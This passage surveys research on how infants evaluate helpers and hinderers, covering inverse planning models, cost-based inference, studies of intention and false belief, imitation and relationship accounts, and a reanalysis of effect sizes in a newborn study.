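The weight rho (ρ) is how much the character cares about the protagonist. It is positive for a helper, negative for a hinderer and zero for an indifferent character. The formula doesn't depend on any particular movement, so it covers pushing someone along, shifting a boulder out of their way and stepping aside. An infant who reasoned like this could recognise a kind of help it had never seen.

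### One push, in numbers

Suppose reaching the top is worth 4 to the climber, who has an even chance of getting there alone. A second character can push it up, which guarantees success, push it down, which guarantees failure, or stay out of it. Either push costs the character 1, and staying out costs nothing. Let β be 1, and let ρ be +1, 0 or −1. (All these numbers are invented.)

A helper's utility is 1 × 4 − 1 = 3 for pushing up, 1 × 2 = 2 for staying out, and 1 × 0 − 1 = −1 for pushing down. The exponentials of these utilities are 20.09, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 27.85, so a helper pushes up with probability 20.09 ÷ 27.85, or 72.1%. The table gives the equivalent figures for the other two characters. It also gives what an observer should believe after one upward push if all three weights seemed equally likely at the start.

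| Weight ρ | Belief before | Chance of pushing up | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (helper) | 33.3% | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| 0 (indifferent) | 33.3% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| −1 (hinderer) | 33.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

After a second push in the same situation, the observer would be 92% sure that the character was a helper. But the conclusion also depends on the prior. An observer who began 80% sure that the character was indifferent, and split the rest evenly, would be only 30% sure that it was a helper after one push.

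Ullman and colleagues tested their full inverse planning model against the judgments of 20 adults, who watched a large and a small figure move around a maze and judged the large one's goal. They compared it with a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The inverse planning model's predictions correlated with people's judgments of helping at 0.86 and of hindering at 0.81, against 0.67 and 0.66 for the cue model. The cue model did slightly better when the large figure just wanted to reach an object. But it generalized poorly to new scenes, and its correlation fell to 0.42 when Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one.

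The adults' judgments did not always match the inverse planning model. In one scene, the large figure gave the small one a single push towards a goal it had almost reached, then left. The adults took this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, since the small figure hardly needed the push. Adults may give some credit for looking helpful.

Real helpers can also be hard to recognise. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) animated a helpful robot that simply chose its best actions. It looked indifferent because the character it cared about reached its goal alone. When they chose the actions to make the characters' relationship obvious, viewers in one study were nine times more likely to identify it. Infant experiments also use shows designed to be clear. The help babies see at home is presumably more ambiguous, so learning from it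 would be harder than we would expect from the experiments.

### What effort reveals

In 2016, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a general version of this idea, the *naive utility calculus*. On this account, people, including young children, assume that others choose actions by weighing rewards against costs. We can then infer how much someone wants a thing from what they will go through to get it.

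In the worked example, seeing a push raises the belief in a helper to 84% if the push costs 3, compared with 76% if it costs 1. Failing to help looks worse when helping would have been easy. A character who stays out lowers that belief from 33% to 24% if a push would have cost 1, but only to 31% if it would have cost 3.

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Shari Liu and colleagues tested whether infants reason about costs. Infants watched an agent reach two goals equally often but work harder for one, for example by jumping a higher barrier. The infants then expected the agent to choose that goal when both were easy to reach. The result held whether the obstacle was a barrier, a gap or a slope, so infants were probably not responding to one visual feature such as height. These agents were pursuing their own goals, though, and the infants were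 older than many of those in the helper studies.

In 2015, Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz studied how toddlers judge refusals to help. One puppet could work a toy easily and another only with difficulty, and both refused to help someone with it. The toddlers judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because it had a better excuse, but they preferred the competent one. If infants also like competence, then reaching for a puppet can't be a pure measure of how kind they think it is.

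Lindsey Powell's *adopted utility calculus* (2022) applies the same reasoning to relationships. Powell proposes that infants understand affiliation as one individual consistently taking on another's goals and needs, which in Ullman's formula would be a lasting positive ρ. Helping, sharing or imitating may be a sign of this. Powell argues that the idea explains many findings about infants without assuming an innate moral sense. It still needs a further assumption to explain why infants themselves prefer the helper, perhaps that they expect someone who adopts a stranger's goals to adopt theirs as well.

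### What the helper knew

If infants judge by motives, they should judge the same action differently depending on what the actor knew. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues tested this with 90 ten-month-olds in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (2013). A lion puppet repeatedly reached through an opening in a wall and grasped the same toy. Doors then blocked the way. Two elephants took turns lifting a door. One gave the lion access to the toy it had grasped before, and the other gave it access to a different toy.

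The experimenters varied whether the lion originally had two toys to choose from, since only a choice reveals a preference. They also varied whether the elephants had been there to see it. The elephants' actions were the same throughout.

| Lion chose between two toys | Elephants were watching | Infants who reached for the elephant that gave access to the earlier toy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24 of 30 |
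| Yes | No | 14 of 30 |
| No, there was only one | Yes | 14 of 30 |

Infants favoured an elephant only when the lion had a preference and the elephants could have known about it. Hamlin and colleagues' inverse planning model predicts this, because an elephant that doesn't know what the lion wants can't be trying to provide it. If infants tracked the lion's preference but ignored what the elephants knew, they should have favoured the same elephant in both groups where the lion had a preference. A cue-based rule, such as liking whoever lets the lion repeat its earlier action, predicts that infants would favour an elephant in all three groups.

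Hamlin and colleagues compared the models by calculating how many times more probable the infants' choices were under one than another, a ratio called a Bayes factor. When they derived exact proportions from each model, the ratio favoured the full model over the one that ignored the elephants' knowledge by 187 to 1. When they let the predicted preference be anything above chance, that ratio fell to 5.8 to 1, and the ratio favouring the full model over the one that predicts a preference in every group was 34 to 1. The result is therefore strong evidence against the simple cue, but only moderate evidence that infants considered what the elephants knew. Someone who began at even odds between the full model and the one that ignored the elephants' knowledge should end up about 85% confident in the full model.

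Another possible explanation is that seeing something new distracted infants in two of the groups, which may have hidden a preference. Infants whose elephants had been absent first saw them when the doors appeared, and infants who had seen only one toy first saw the second toy then. The similar attention that infants in all three groups paid to the events counts against this explanation. But 14 of 30 is an imprecise result, compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 66%.

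### Failed attempts, accidents and false beliefs

Researchers can also separate motive from outcome by showing infants a character who tries to help and fails. Hamlin (2013) reported in *Cognition* that eight-month-olds preferred a failed helper to a failed hinderer. Five-month-olds had no such preference, although neither age group judged by outcome alone. The evidence that infants care about intentions therefore starts at a later age than the evidence that they prefer helpers, so anyone arguing from the behaviour of three- or five-month-olds can't simply assume that these infants judge by intention.

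In a related study at another laboratory, *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) studied whom infants expect the *climber* to approach. When the helper had succeeded, 12-month-olds looked longer if the climber approached the hinderer (26.7 seconds) than if it approached the helper (11.0). When the helper had tried and failed, their looking times did not differ reliably. Sixteen-month-olds did distinguish a failed helper from a hinderer, and so did 12-month-olds when the show left the outcomes unclear. These results support a sensitivity to intentions, but the study isn't a direct replication of Hamlin's, and each test group had only eight infants. Predicting someone else's preference may also be harder than forming one's own.

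*Social Evaluation of Intentional, Truly Accidental, and Negligently Accidental Helpers and Harmers* (2017) reports that ten-month-olds judge accidental help and harm by intention, unless negligence caused the accident.

False beliefs are a harder test because the infant has to track a view of the world that it knows is wrong. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested 15-month-olds with a version of the show in which two rabbits open different boxes for a bear, and varied whether the rabbits had seen the toys swap places. When the rabbits had seen the swap, 17 of 22 toddlers reached for the rabbit that opened the box with the bear's toy. When the rabbits hadn't seen it, 19 of 24 reached for the one that opened the toy's original box, where it should have thought the toy still was, even though this rabbit gave the bear the wrong toy.

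In this first experiment, the boxes were transparent when the rabbits knew about the swap and opaque when they didn't. Woo and Spelke therefore used opaque boxes for both groups in a second experiment, over video calls, and toddlers again looked longer at the well-meaning rabbit (58% and 57% of their looking time). A third experiment tested whether toddlers just liked the rabbit that copied the bear. The toys swapped places while the rabbits watched and swapped back while the rabbits were away, so the well-meaning rabbit now opened the box that the bear had not used. Toddlers still preferred that rabbit (58%).

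The result recurred twice within one preregistered project, and the same researchers later found a similar preference in eight-month-olds. Independent replication would be stronger evidence, because other tests of false-belief understanding in toddlers have often failed to replicate. Woo and Spelke suggest that toddlers track beliefs better when the beliefs matter to someone else. That is plausible, but researchers would need to test it by comparing the same toddlers on matched tasks in which a rabbit fetches a toy either for the bear or for itself. Toddlers might instead track only where each rabbit last saw the toy, without understanding that the rabbit has a false belief.

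Another oddity is that children under four tend to judge by outcomes when experimenters ask them in words. Perhaps these children understand more than their answers show. Or perhaps toddlers who reach for a rabbit aren't making the same kind of judgment.

These studies need large replications, because the original hill result looked just as clear before Lucca and colleagues failed to replicate it. That failure doesn't refute these studies, which used other characters and events.

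### Recognising help by sight

People might recognise helping without inferring motives, just as they can identify a face without reasoning about it. SocialGNN, a graph neural network, models this possibility. It represents the characters and objects in a scene as points in a network and links them when, for example, they are touching. From labelled examples, it learns to classify the interaction as friendly, neutral or hostile.

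Researchers have tested SocialGNN and inverse planning on the same animations of two shapes moving in a simple physical world. *PHASE* (2021) introduced these animations and found that inverse planning beat the neural networks of the time. SocialGNN's judgments later matched people's better than inverse planning's did on scenes like its training scenes, and it needed far less computing. It did worse on scenes with new layouts and goals.

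Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, compared inverse planning and SocialGNN again, using a version of inverse planning that simulates physical forces. Its judgments correlated with people's at 0.82 for the shapes' goals and 0.78 for their relationship. The correlations were below 0.6 for SocialGNN and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that newer versions have since replaced.

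In the most revealing scenes, two shapes pulled the same object towards different places. SocialGNN misclassified the relationship every time, often as cooperation, presumably because the shapes moved together. The inverse planning model identified the relationship correctly in 91% of these scenes, since two shapes with the same goal would not move like that. But it was less accurate than people about the shapes' exact goals (59% against 76%). It also has to run many simulations for every scene, which Ying and colleagues doubt people do when they recognise an interaction at a glance.

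The visual approach can be simpler still. Qin (2025), in *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior*, removed features of individual faces and objects and kept only relations between pairs, such as gaze and touch. The reduced network predicted people's judgments as well as SocialGNN did. People probably use both methods. *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain* compared a graph network and an inverse planning model with activity in the brain's social regions, and each explained some activity that the other did not.

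All these comparisons used adults. For infants, the visual approach has to explain the lion experiment, in which the elephants lifted the doors in the same way every time. A network that remembers earlier scenes could learn that it matters who was watching, but it would need examples where this made a difference. SocialGNN also learned from labelled scenes. Nobody tells a six-month-old which interactions are friendly, so an infant would need some other signal, such as how the people involved react.

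### Relationships as part of the situation

A positive ρ says that one individual cares about another's welfare, which isn't the same as being close to them. Two coworkers may want each other to succeed and still not want to drink from the same cup. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, published in September 2026, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) treat a relationship as a feature of the situation, rather like a wall. A wall makes some actions tiring, and a formal relationship makes some actions uncomfortable:

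cost = physical effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much an action, such as sharing a burrito bite by bite, exposes two people to each other. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and gamma (γ) sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If the risk is 4 and γ is 1, sharing causes three units of discomfort for a pair with an intimacy of 0.25, but only one unit for a pair with an intimacy of 0.75.

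In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 people read short stories and judged what the characters wanted, how close their relationship was, or how much effort the alternatives would take. When two people bit from the same burrito, readers inferred that they were close, but less strongly if the pair badly wanted the food or a knife was hard to get. The model's predictions correlated with average judgments at about 0.99. A standard inverse planning model couldn't infer closeness because Chen and colleagues had left relationships out of it.

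A single kind act that an infant sees could have several causes. The helper might push the climber because it is generally kind, because it cares about this climber, or because their relationship makes helping easy. The studies of the lion and the bear suggest that infants consider what a helper knows and intends, but don't distinguish between these causes.

### What a good fit says about origins

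As with the connectionist networks, a good fit doesn't show how infants came to choose as they do. Hamlin and colleagues assumed an observer who starts with no opinion about whether the elephants are kind, but expects the lion to strongly prefer one of the toys. A real infant might be born with similar assumptions or acquire them from months of watching people. The researchers also supplied the categories of helping, hindering and indifference, which they describe as natural to adults.

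Some modellers draw a conclusion about origins. *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (2019) argues that nothing children see or hear is explicitly moral, so the mind must supply something that experience does not. It proposes that people build models of other minds, including what those minds think about each other. Like other arguments from the poverty of the stimulus, this one needs evidence about what children encounter. Even if the argument is right, the unlearned part might be an ability to think about minds, with no moral content.

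The ages in these studies don't settle the dispute between Hamlin and Spelke either. The infants in the lion experiment were 10 months old, about the age when Spelke thinks children begin to combine ideas about agents and social beings. The preference for failed helpers at eight months is harder for her to explain, though she would expect five-month-olds to lack it, as they did.

A good fit can still rule out some accounts of what infants learn. If ten-month-olds consider what the elephants knew, a learning account can't rely on a fixed liking for certain movements. It has to explain how infants learn that what someone has seen affects what they can intend. A nativist has to explain the same ability, either by including it in the moral core or by showing how it develops.

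Even then, these models would explain only part of social evaluation. An observer can use inverse planning to infer who is probably a helper, but not to decide whom to like. Hamlin and colleagues linked the two by assuming that the more helpful an elephant seemed, the more often infants would choose it. But a baby could do the same calculation, correctly identify the hinderer, and still reach for it. The model does not explain why babies favour a positive ρ, whether the reason is an inborn liking or the memory of being helped.

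## Finding out whether the preference is moral, relational or self-interested

A baby might understand a helping show perfectly and still reach for the helper for reasons that have little to do with morality. Take the show in which one rabbit rolls a ball back to a bear and another rabbit runs off with it. A baby who picks the helpful rabbit may be doing any of the following:

- approving of what the rabbit did (the moral reading)
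- liking a character that engages with others, whether or not it helps them (the engagement reading)
- taking the rabbit for a friend of the bear, and finding such loyalty attractive (the relationship reading)
- choosing a useful companion for itself (the partner reading)

More than one of the moral, relational and self-interested explanations can be true at once, just as someone can admire a generous colleague and also hope for a favour. But the explanations lead to different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

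| Situation | Moral | Engagement | Relationship | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A helper against a character that only copies the protagonist | Prefers the helper | No clear preference | Prefers whichever seems closer to the protagonist | Prefers the helper, if help is worth more than company |
| The helper meets somebody new | Expects more help, if the infant judges the character and not just the act | Expects it to engage, not necessarily to help | No particular expectation | Expects more help, at least for the infant itself |
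| The protagonist is someone the infant dislikes | Still prefers the helper, unless the protagonist deserved worse | Still prefers the helper | May reject the helper as the protagonist's friend | May prefer the hinderer as an ally |

The moral reading doesn't require infants to judge character. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2025) note in *Helping and hindering guide infants’ expectations about future behavior* that an infant could feel good about what a helper did without expecting the helper to be nice in future.

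### Liking whoever joins in

Helpers usually do what the protagonist is trying to do. The helper on the hill goes up, like the climber, and the helper at the box pulls on the same lid as the protagonist. In *Third-Party Preferences for Imitators in Preverbal Infants*, Powell and Spelke (2018) tested whether such copying is enough to attract infants.

In the animations, a central character jumped three times and made a sound each time. One of its neighbours then jumped and made the same sound, and the other jumped and made a different one. Afterwards, 24 infants aged 4 to 5.5 months looked at the imitator for 6.70 seconds and at the other neighbour for 4.40 seconds. An earlier experiment with 48 infants had found a smaller difference (6.71 against 5.34 seconds). Half of those infants had also seen the central character approach both neighbours, and the difference was absent in that half.

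Powell and Spelke reversed the roles to test whether infants had preferred the sound they heard more often, or anyone involved in a friendly exchange. This time the neighbours jumped first and the central character copied only one of them. The 72 infants looked about equally long at the neighbour it had copied (6.44 seconds) and the one it hadn't (6.03). So infants seem to be drawn to characters that imitate, but not to characters that others imitate.

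Powell and Spelke then used the hill scenario with 16 infants aged about 12 months. After the climber had failed twice to get up the slope, one character landed in front of it and copied its attempts. Another character moved down the slope from the top and back up again. Neither character affected the climber's progress, but 13 of the 16 infants reached for the imitator. Powell and Spelke accept that infants may also truly prefer helpers, but say researchers can't tell whether they do without using helpers that don't imitate, or comparing imitators that help with imitators that don't.

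Hamlin replies that some experiments already do this. In the 2007 study, the neutral character moved up the hill as the helper did, but independently of the climber, and infants still chose the helper. Chae and Song reported the same preference in 2018. However, a character that goes uphill independently may not seem to be copying anyone, whereas Powell and Spelke's imitator acted right after the climber had failed. A fairer test would let infants choose between that imitator and a helper that pushes the climber up.

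Hamlin has better evidence from experiments that separate helping from imitation. Eight-month-olds who knew which toy a bear wanted preferred the rabbit that gave the bear access to it, although the other rabbit copied the bear more closely. And when a climber's loose pupils made its goal unclear, infants didn't favour the character that pushed it up, even though that character still moved as the climber did.

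The failed replication in 37 laboratories is also a problem for the engagement reading. The helper in that show moved uphill with the climber, so it should have attracted even infants who didn't understand that it was helping, but the infants didn't prefer it. The 16 infants in Powell and Spelke's hill experiment were older than those in the replication, which might explain the different results, but the sample was also small.

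Infants don't seem to prefer characters for every kind of social engagement. Thomas, Saxe and Spelke, in *Infants use imitation but not comforting or social synchrony to evaluate those in social interactions*, found that infants did not prefer characters for comforting others or moving in time with them. If infants liked engagement in general, they should have preferred characters who did either. The comforting result is also some evidence against the moral reading, since comforting is kind. However, a 2023 experiment by Biro found that 12-month-olds preferred someone who comforted a person in distress to someone who ignored the distress.

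Powell and Spelke suggest that infants like imitators because imitation shows that a character pays attention to others and can coordinate with them. That makes an imitator a good companion, so their version of the engagement reading is partly a partner reading.

### A kind character or a good friend

*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of the relational interpretation. In each of its four preregistered experiments, 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months watched animations at home.

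In Experiment 1, a yellow ball struggled to push a boulder up a hill. One character helped it, and another pushed it and the boulder back down. The three then met again in a new place, where a wall stood between the ball and a platform it wanted to reach. In some trials the former helper moved the wall out of the way, and in others the former hinderer did. Infants looked for 20.9 seconds when the hinderer helped and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, as though the hinderer's kindness surprised them. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45).

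Experiment 2 was the same except that a lavender cone replaced the ball in the second scene. Infants looked for 19.4 seconds when the hinderer helped and 19.6 when the helper did. Chance would produce such a large difference between the two experiments only about 3% of the time. So these infants apparently expected the helper to help the same individual again, but not to help just anyone. With 52 infants, though, the test couldn't exclude a weak expectation about the cone, with a true effect of up to roughly d = 0.27.

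In Experiment 3, the helper had to choose between its original partner and a newcomer. If infants thought the helper and its partner were friends, they might have been surprised to see the helper choose the newcomer, but they looked about equally long at both choices (18.0 and 18.3 seconds). Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants didn't know which of the two the helper cared about more. This is reasonable, since the newcomer could have been an even closer friend. But the relationship interpretation would then fit either result, so this result doesn't support it.

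In Experiment 4, three characters, A, B and C, each needed help to reach a ball. The helper helped A when A was alone, chose B over A, and chose C over B, three times each. A and C then appeared together for the first time. Infants looked longer when the helper chose A (8.74 seconds) than when it chose C (7.39 seconds; d = 0.37). Thinking the helper was kind would not have been enough to make them expect it to choose C, because a kind helper might choose either.

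Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants placed the helper's care for all three characters on a common scale. But infants could have expected the helper to choose C without considering B, simply because the helper had passed over A three times and had never passed over C. A chain of five characters would avoid this problem. The second and fourth characters would each have been chosen over one neighbour and passed over for the other, so infants could only predict a choice between them by working along the chain.

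Even on the simpler explanation, infants tracked how the helper treated particular individuals. They seem to track imitation in a similar way. *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* reports that when a person showed distress, 12-month-olds looked first and longer at the puppet that had imitated that person. They did not do so when the distressed person was new. Pepe and Powell (2025), in *Infants' Expectations for Helping in Imitators*, found that infants expected an imitator to help the character it had copied, but not a new one.

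Other studies suggest that infants do have expectations about how a character will treat new individuals. In a typical study, infants aged 14 months or more watch one character hinder another, then watch the hinderer divide things between two new recipients. Infants usually look longer at an unequal division than an equal one, but after seeing the hindering they look equally long at both. Woo and colleagues cite this work, including studies by Gill and Sommerville and by Zeng and colleagues, as evidence that infants may infer traits.

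Pepe and colleagues reply that an infant who considered the hinderer nasty should have been surprised by a *fair* division. Looking equally long at fair and unfair divisions suggests only that the infant had no expectation. The researchers speculate that infants normally take someone who hands things out for a leader or caregiver, and that a hinderer seems unsuited to the role. They also consider whether infants infer a bad character from hindering but only a relationship from helping. If so, infants in Experiment 2 should have been surprised when the hinderer helped the cone, but they weren't.

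Infants may still be able to infer dispositions. In Experiments 1 and 2 they saw the helper help only one individual, which is weak evidence of general kindness even for an adult. Pepe and colleagues propose showing infants a helper that treats several individuals equally well. Their experiments also measured what infants expected, not whom they liked, and an infant could believe that the rabbit is the bear's friend but like the rabbit for some other reason.

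### Characters that act out of character

If infants judge character, they should be able to form a view of someone who is usually kind but occasionally isn't. The 11-month-olds tested by Woo and colleagues had trouble with this when one of two rabbits acted out of character in one of its five turns.

An infant who simply added a point for each kind act and subtracted one for each unkind act would have found the task easy. With two consistent rabbits, the helper would have scored +4 and the hinderer −4. A rabbit that helped four times and hindered once would have scored +3, against −5 for a rabbit that always hindered. The gap is eight points in both cases, but infants' preference was much weaker with the inconsistent rabbit. When its one unkind act came last, they looked at the more helpful rabbit for 12.01 seconds and the other for 9.64. When it came first, the times were 8.79 and 7.99,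 which did not differ reliably.

Infants also did not seem surprised when a rabbit changed its behaviour on its last turn. Their looking time rose from 9.57 to 11.10 seconds for the rabbit that changed and from 10.21 to 10.40 seconds for the one that didn't, and the difference between these increases was not reliable. This is a problem for both the relationship reading and the idea that infants infer dispositions. The bear was the same throughout, so an infant who had inferred either a friendship or a kind nature should have expected the rabbit to keep helping it.

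The infants may have needed more evidence. They saw four turns before the change, whereas infants in Woodward's reaching experiments could see up to 14. Pepe and colleagues cite a study by Duh and colleagues in which infants did respond when a character switched between helping and hindering the same individual.

Other researchers have also found that infants aged 6 to 12 months show no reliable preference when one character is inconsistent, although those aged 15 to 18 months do. In a study by Yucel and colleagues, four-year-olds preferred consistently kind characters to consistently unkind ones but did not distinguish inconsistent characters from either. It therefore seems unlikely that infants in their first year have a settled idea of what someone is like that persists when that person acts inconsistently. They may like or dislike only the acts they have seen.

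### What the infant stands to gain

One way to test the partner reading is to make infants give up something for their preference. Arber Tasimi and Karen Wynn did this in 2016 by having a nice character offer infants a small treat and a mean one offer them a larger treat. Infants accepted the smaller treat unless the difference between the treats was extreme.

Infants' refusal of the larger treat from the mean character suggests a preference strong enough to outweigh some immediate gains, but not all. It doesn't show that they were acting on principle. Someone choosing a partner might also refuse a good offer from an individual who treats others badly, because that individual could harm them later. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let infants take the treats after both characters had left for good. An infant who only wanted to avoid a bad partner should then take the larger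 treat. An infant who objected to the mean character's behaviour might still refuse it, but so might one who disliked anything associated with that character.

Infants' preferences also depend on whom the helper helps. In a 2013 study by Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues, nine-month-olds chose between graham crackers and green beans. According to Lumen Learning's online textbook *Adolescent Development*, they then watched a puppet choose between the same foods before seeing a version of the ball show. When the puppet had chosen the food they didn't want, infants preferred the character that treated the puppet badly.

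This result is hard to explain on the moral reading. Infants also prefer characters who harm a wrongdoer, perhaps from a primitive sense that the wrongdoer deserves it, but this puppet had only preferred a different snack. The partner reading explains the result more easily, since a character who opposes someone unlike the infant may be a useful ally. The relationship reading can also explain it if infants dislike the friends of those they dislike.

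The result suggests that infants can tell good treatment from bad even when they don't prefer the helper. If half the infants in a study disliked the protagonist, the group might split evenly between helper and hinderer even though every infant had understood the show. That could in principle explain some failed replications, but to test this, researchers would first have to measure what infants thought of the protagonist.

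Burns and Sommerville (2014), in *I pick you*, set fairness against group membership. White 15-month-olds watched two adults distribute toys. One gave each recipient two toys, and the other gave three to one recipient and one to the second. The adults handed over covered containers that someone else had filled, then closed their eyes, so they didn't know which of them was being fair. Infants could then take a toy from either adult or approach one of them.

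In the first experiment, both recipients were Asian, and each of the two conditions had 20 infants. Infants favoured the fair distributor when both distributors were white, but showed no preference when the fair one was Asian and the unfair one white. Another 14 infants chose neither distributor, nine of them in the condition with an Asian distributor, so wariness of an unfamiliar-looking adult may have contributed to the result.

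Burns and Sommerville then varied the race of the recipients. Infants were more likely to choose the fair adult when the unfair one had given extra toys to the Asian recipient than when the extra toys had gone to the white recipient. They apparently minded unfairness less when it benefited someone who looked like them. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* reports that 10-month-olds don't prefer fair adults, so the preference may emerge quite late. But the four- and nine-month-olds mentioned earlier did prefer a character who tried to share equally.

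Another measure of preference is whom toddlers choose to help. In 2013, Dahl, Schuck and Campos let toddlers help either an adult who had returned someone's ball or one who had taken it. Only the oldest toddlers reliably helped the kinder adult first, and most toddlers of all ages were willing to help both. Dahl and Killen cite this study to argue that infants' preferences are only relative. The result is also hard to reconcile with a strong partner reading, on which toddlers should reserve their help for people likely to return it. But very young children enjoy helping for its own sake, and handing something over takes little effort.

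### What would make the preference moral

Philosophers disagree about what makes an evaluation moral, but an infant's preference would more plausibly count as moral if it reflected concern for the victim, impartiality, and a sense of what people ought to do. Researchers have tested the first two in infants to some extent.

*Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* reports that 10-month-olds who had watched one shape attack another preferred the victim. They might only have been avoiding the aggressor, so a second experiment tested 24 more infants with a neutral shape added. Half chose between the neutral shape and the victim, and half between the neutral shape and the aggressor. Infants preferred the victim to the neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the aggressor. A victim isn't an obviously useful ally, so this is some evidence against a purely self-interested preference, although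 infants might like victims because they seem harmless.

But sympathy for a victim and dislike of an aggressor could be separate reactions. The dislike would rest on concern for the victim only if infants disliked the aggressor *because* the victim suffers. Researchers could test this by having the aggressor do the same thing to a victim that gets upset and to one that plainly doesn't mind. If infants disliked the aggressor equally in both cases, they would be responding to the attack itself rather than to the harm.

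An observer can be uninvolved and still be partial, like a football fan watching from the stands. The infants in the 2007 study were uninvolved, and Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom took that as a sign of impartiality. To show impartiality, infants would have to evaluate an act the same way whether it affected someone like them or someone unlike them.

The white infants who favoured a fair white adult when both recipients were Asian came closest to impartiality, since neither recipient belonged to their own group. But Burns and Sommerville's second experiment and the study with crackers and beans both found that infants' choices depended on who benefited or suffered. Infants could still be moral, because adults are partial too. Pepe and colleagues note that adults sometimes think well of people who mistreat the adults' rivals. Still, because infants' choices were partial in these studies, nobody can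 base the case for a moral core on infants' impartiality.

A moral preference is the hardest of the three to test, because infants look longer at unusual events whether or not they think those events are wrong. *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* comes close to testing for one. Infants looked longer when a third character did something nasty to an individual who had shared unfairly than to one who had shared fairly. They looked equally long in both cases when the third character only moved an object nearby.

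The paper's interpretation is that infants preferred to watch a sequence that made sense, with bad treatment following bad behaviour. An infant who thought the unfair individual deserved it would have the same preference, but so would one who merely grouped unpleasant things together. The paper considers a third possibility, that infants pay more attention to potentially antisocial characters.

A better test would make bad behaviour common. Infants could watch a group of puppets who nearly always run off with one another's toys, and then one puppet who gives a toy back. If infants only expect what usually happens, they should look longer when the puppet returns the toy and show no sign of objecting to the thefts. If they reached for the generous puppet, that wouldn't be enough to show a sense of obligation, because they might simply like it. They would also have to respond to the thieves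 as if they had broken a rule, for example by expecting someone to scold them, even though theft is common in the group. None of the experiments described here has run this test.

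## Testing babies a few days old

By three months, babies have spent hundreds of waking hours with people who feed and comfort them, so they could have learned to like helpers. Newborns have had much less time to learn this. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested 90 babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Italy, for *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. Hamlin, who led the original hill experiment, was one of the researchers.

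### What the newborns saw

Each newborn sat on a parent's lap, 30 cm from a screen that showed two looping animations side by side for up to a minute. The animations then swapped sides and ran again. Every character was a faceless grey ball.

In Experiment 1, one ball twice moved slightly towards another and back. The other ball then either came and stopped beside it (approach) or came closer and backed away (avoidance). In Experiment 2, a ball halfway up a simplified hill twice moved slightly uphill and slid back. A second ball then pushed it either up to the top or down to the bottom. Experiment 3 showed the same hill videos to new infants.

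In the control videos, the second ball approached, avoided or pushed an inert first ball. Adults almost always described the social videos in terms such as helping or avoiding, but only about 10% of them described the control videos that way.

| Experiment and condition | Looking at approach or upward push | Looking at avoidance or downward push | Infants who looked longer at approach or upward push |
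|---|---|---|---|
| 1, social | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 1, control | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| 2, social | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 2, control | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| 3, social | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time. Across the two groups that watched helping and hindering, 28 of 36 newborns looked longer at helping, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 840 tries. The person who measured their looking didn't know which event was on which side.

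### Checking the effect sizes

The reported effect sizes need some correction. When every infant sees both events, there are two reasonable ways to calculate d. One divides the average difference in looking time between the events by the standard deviation of those differences, which equals t divided by the square root of the number of infants. The other divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the looking times. The table compares both results with the published figures.

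| Comparison | t | Published d | t ÷ √18 | Difference ÷ spread of looking times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, social | 3.62 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Experiment 2, social | 3.73 | 1.53 | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Experiment 2, social, first trial | 2.82 | 5.17 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| Experiment 3, social | 3.46 | 1.31 | 0.82 | 1.31 |

The published figure for Experiment 1 is close to the first calculation, and those for Experiments 2 and 3 are close to the second. The two effects are similar if we calculate them the same way, so the difference between 0.88 and 1.53 is not evidence that newborns respond much more to helping than to approach.

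The effect size of 5.17 can't be right. It is about four times too large, which could happen if someone divided by standard errors instead of standard deviations. All four effect sizes for single trials in Experiment 2 have this problem. There are also smaller slips, such as a missing minus sign in a confidence interval, but none of them turns a significant result into a null one. The raw data are public, so anyone can redo the analysis.

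The small groups are a bigger concern. With 18 infants, a difference is statistically significant only if the effect is at least 0.50 by the first calculation. The 64% preference that Margoni and Tan estimated for older infants corresponds to roughly 0.36. If newborns' preference were that size, an experiment like this would detect it less than a third of the time, and three such experiments would all detect it only about 3% of the time. So either the researchers were lucky, newborns respond more strongly than older babies, or something other than helpfulness drew newborns to these videos.

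Geraci and colleagues also excluded 27 of the 117 newborns they tested, 17 of them for looking at one side of the screen more than 85% of the time. They had set this rule in advance, but it makes the average preference somewhat larger, because the videos swapped sides and these babies would have looked about equally at both events.

### What the controls leave open

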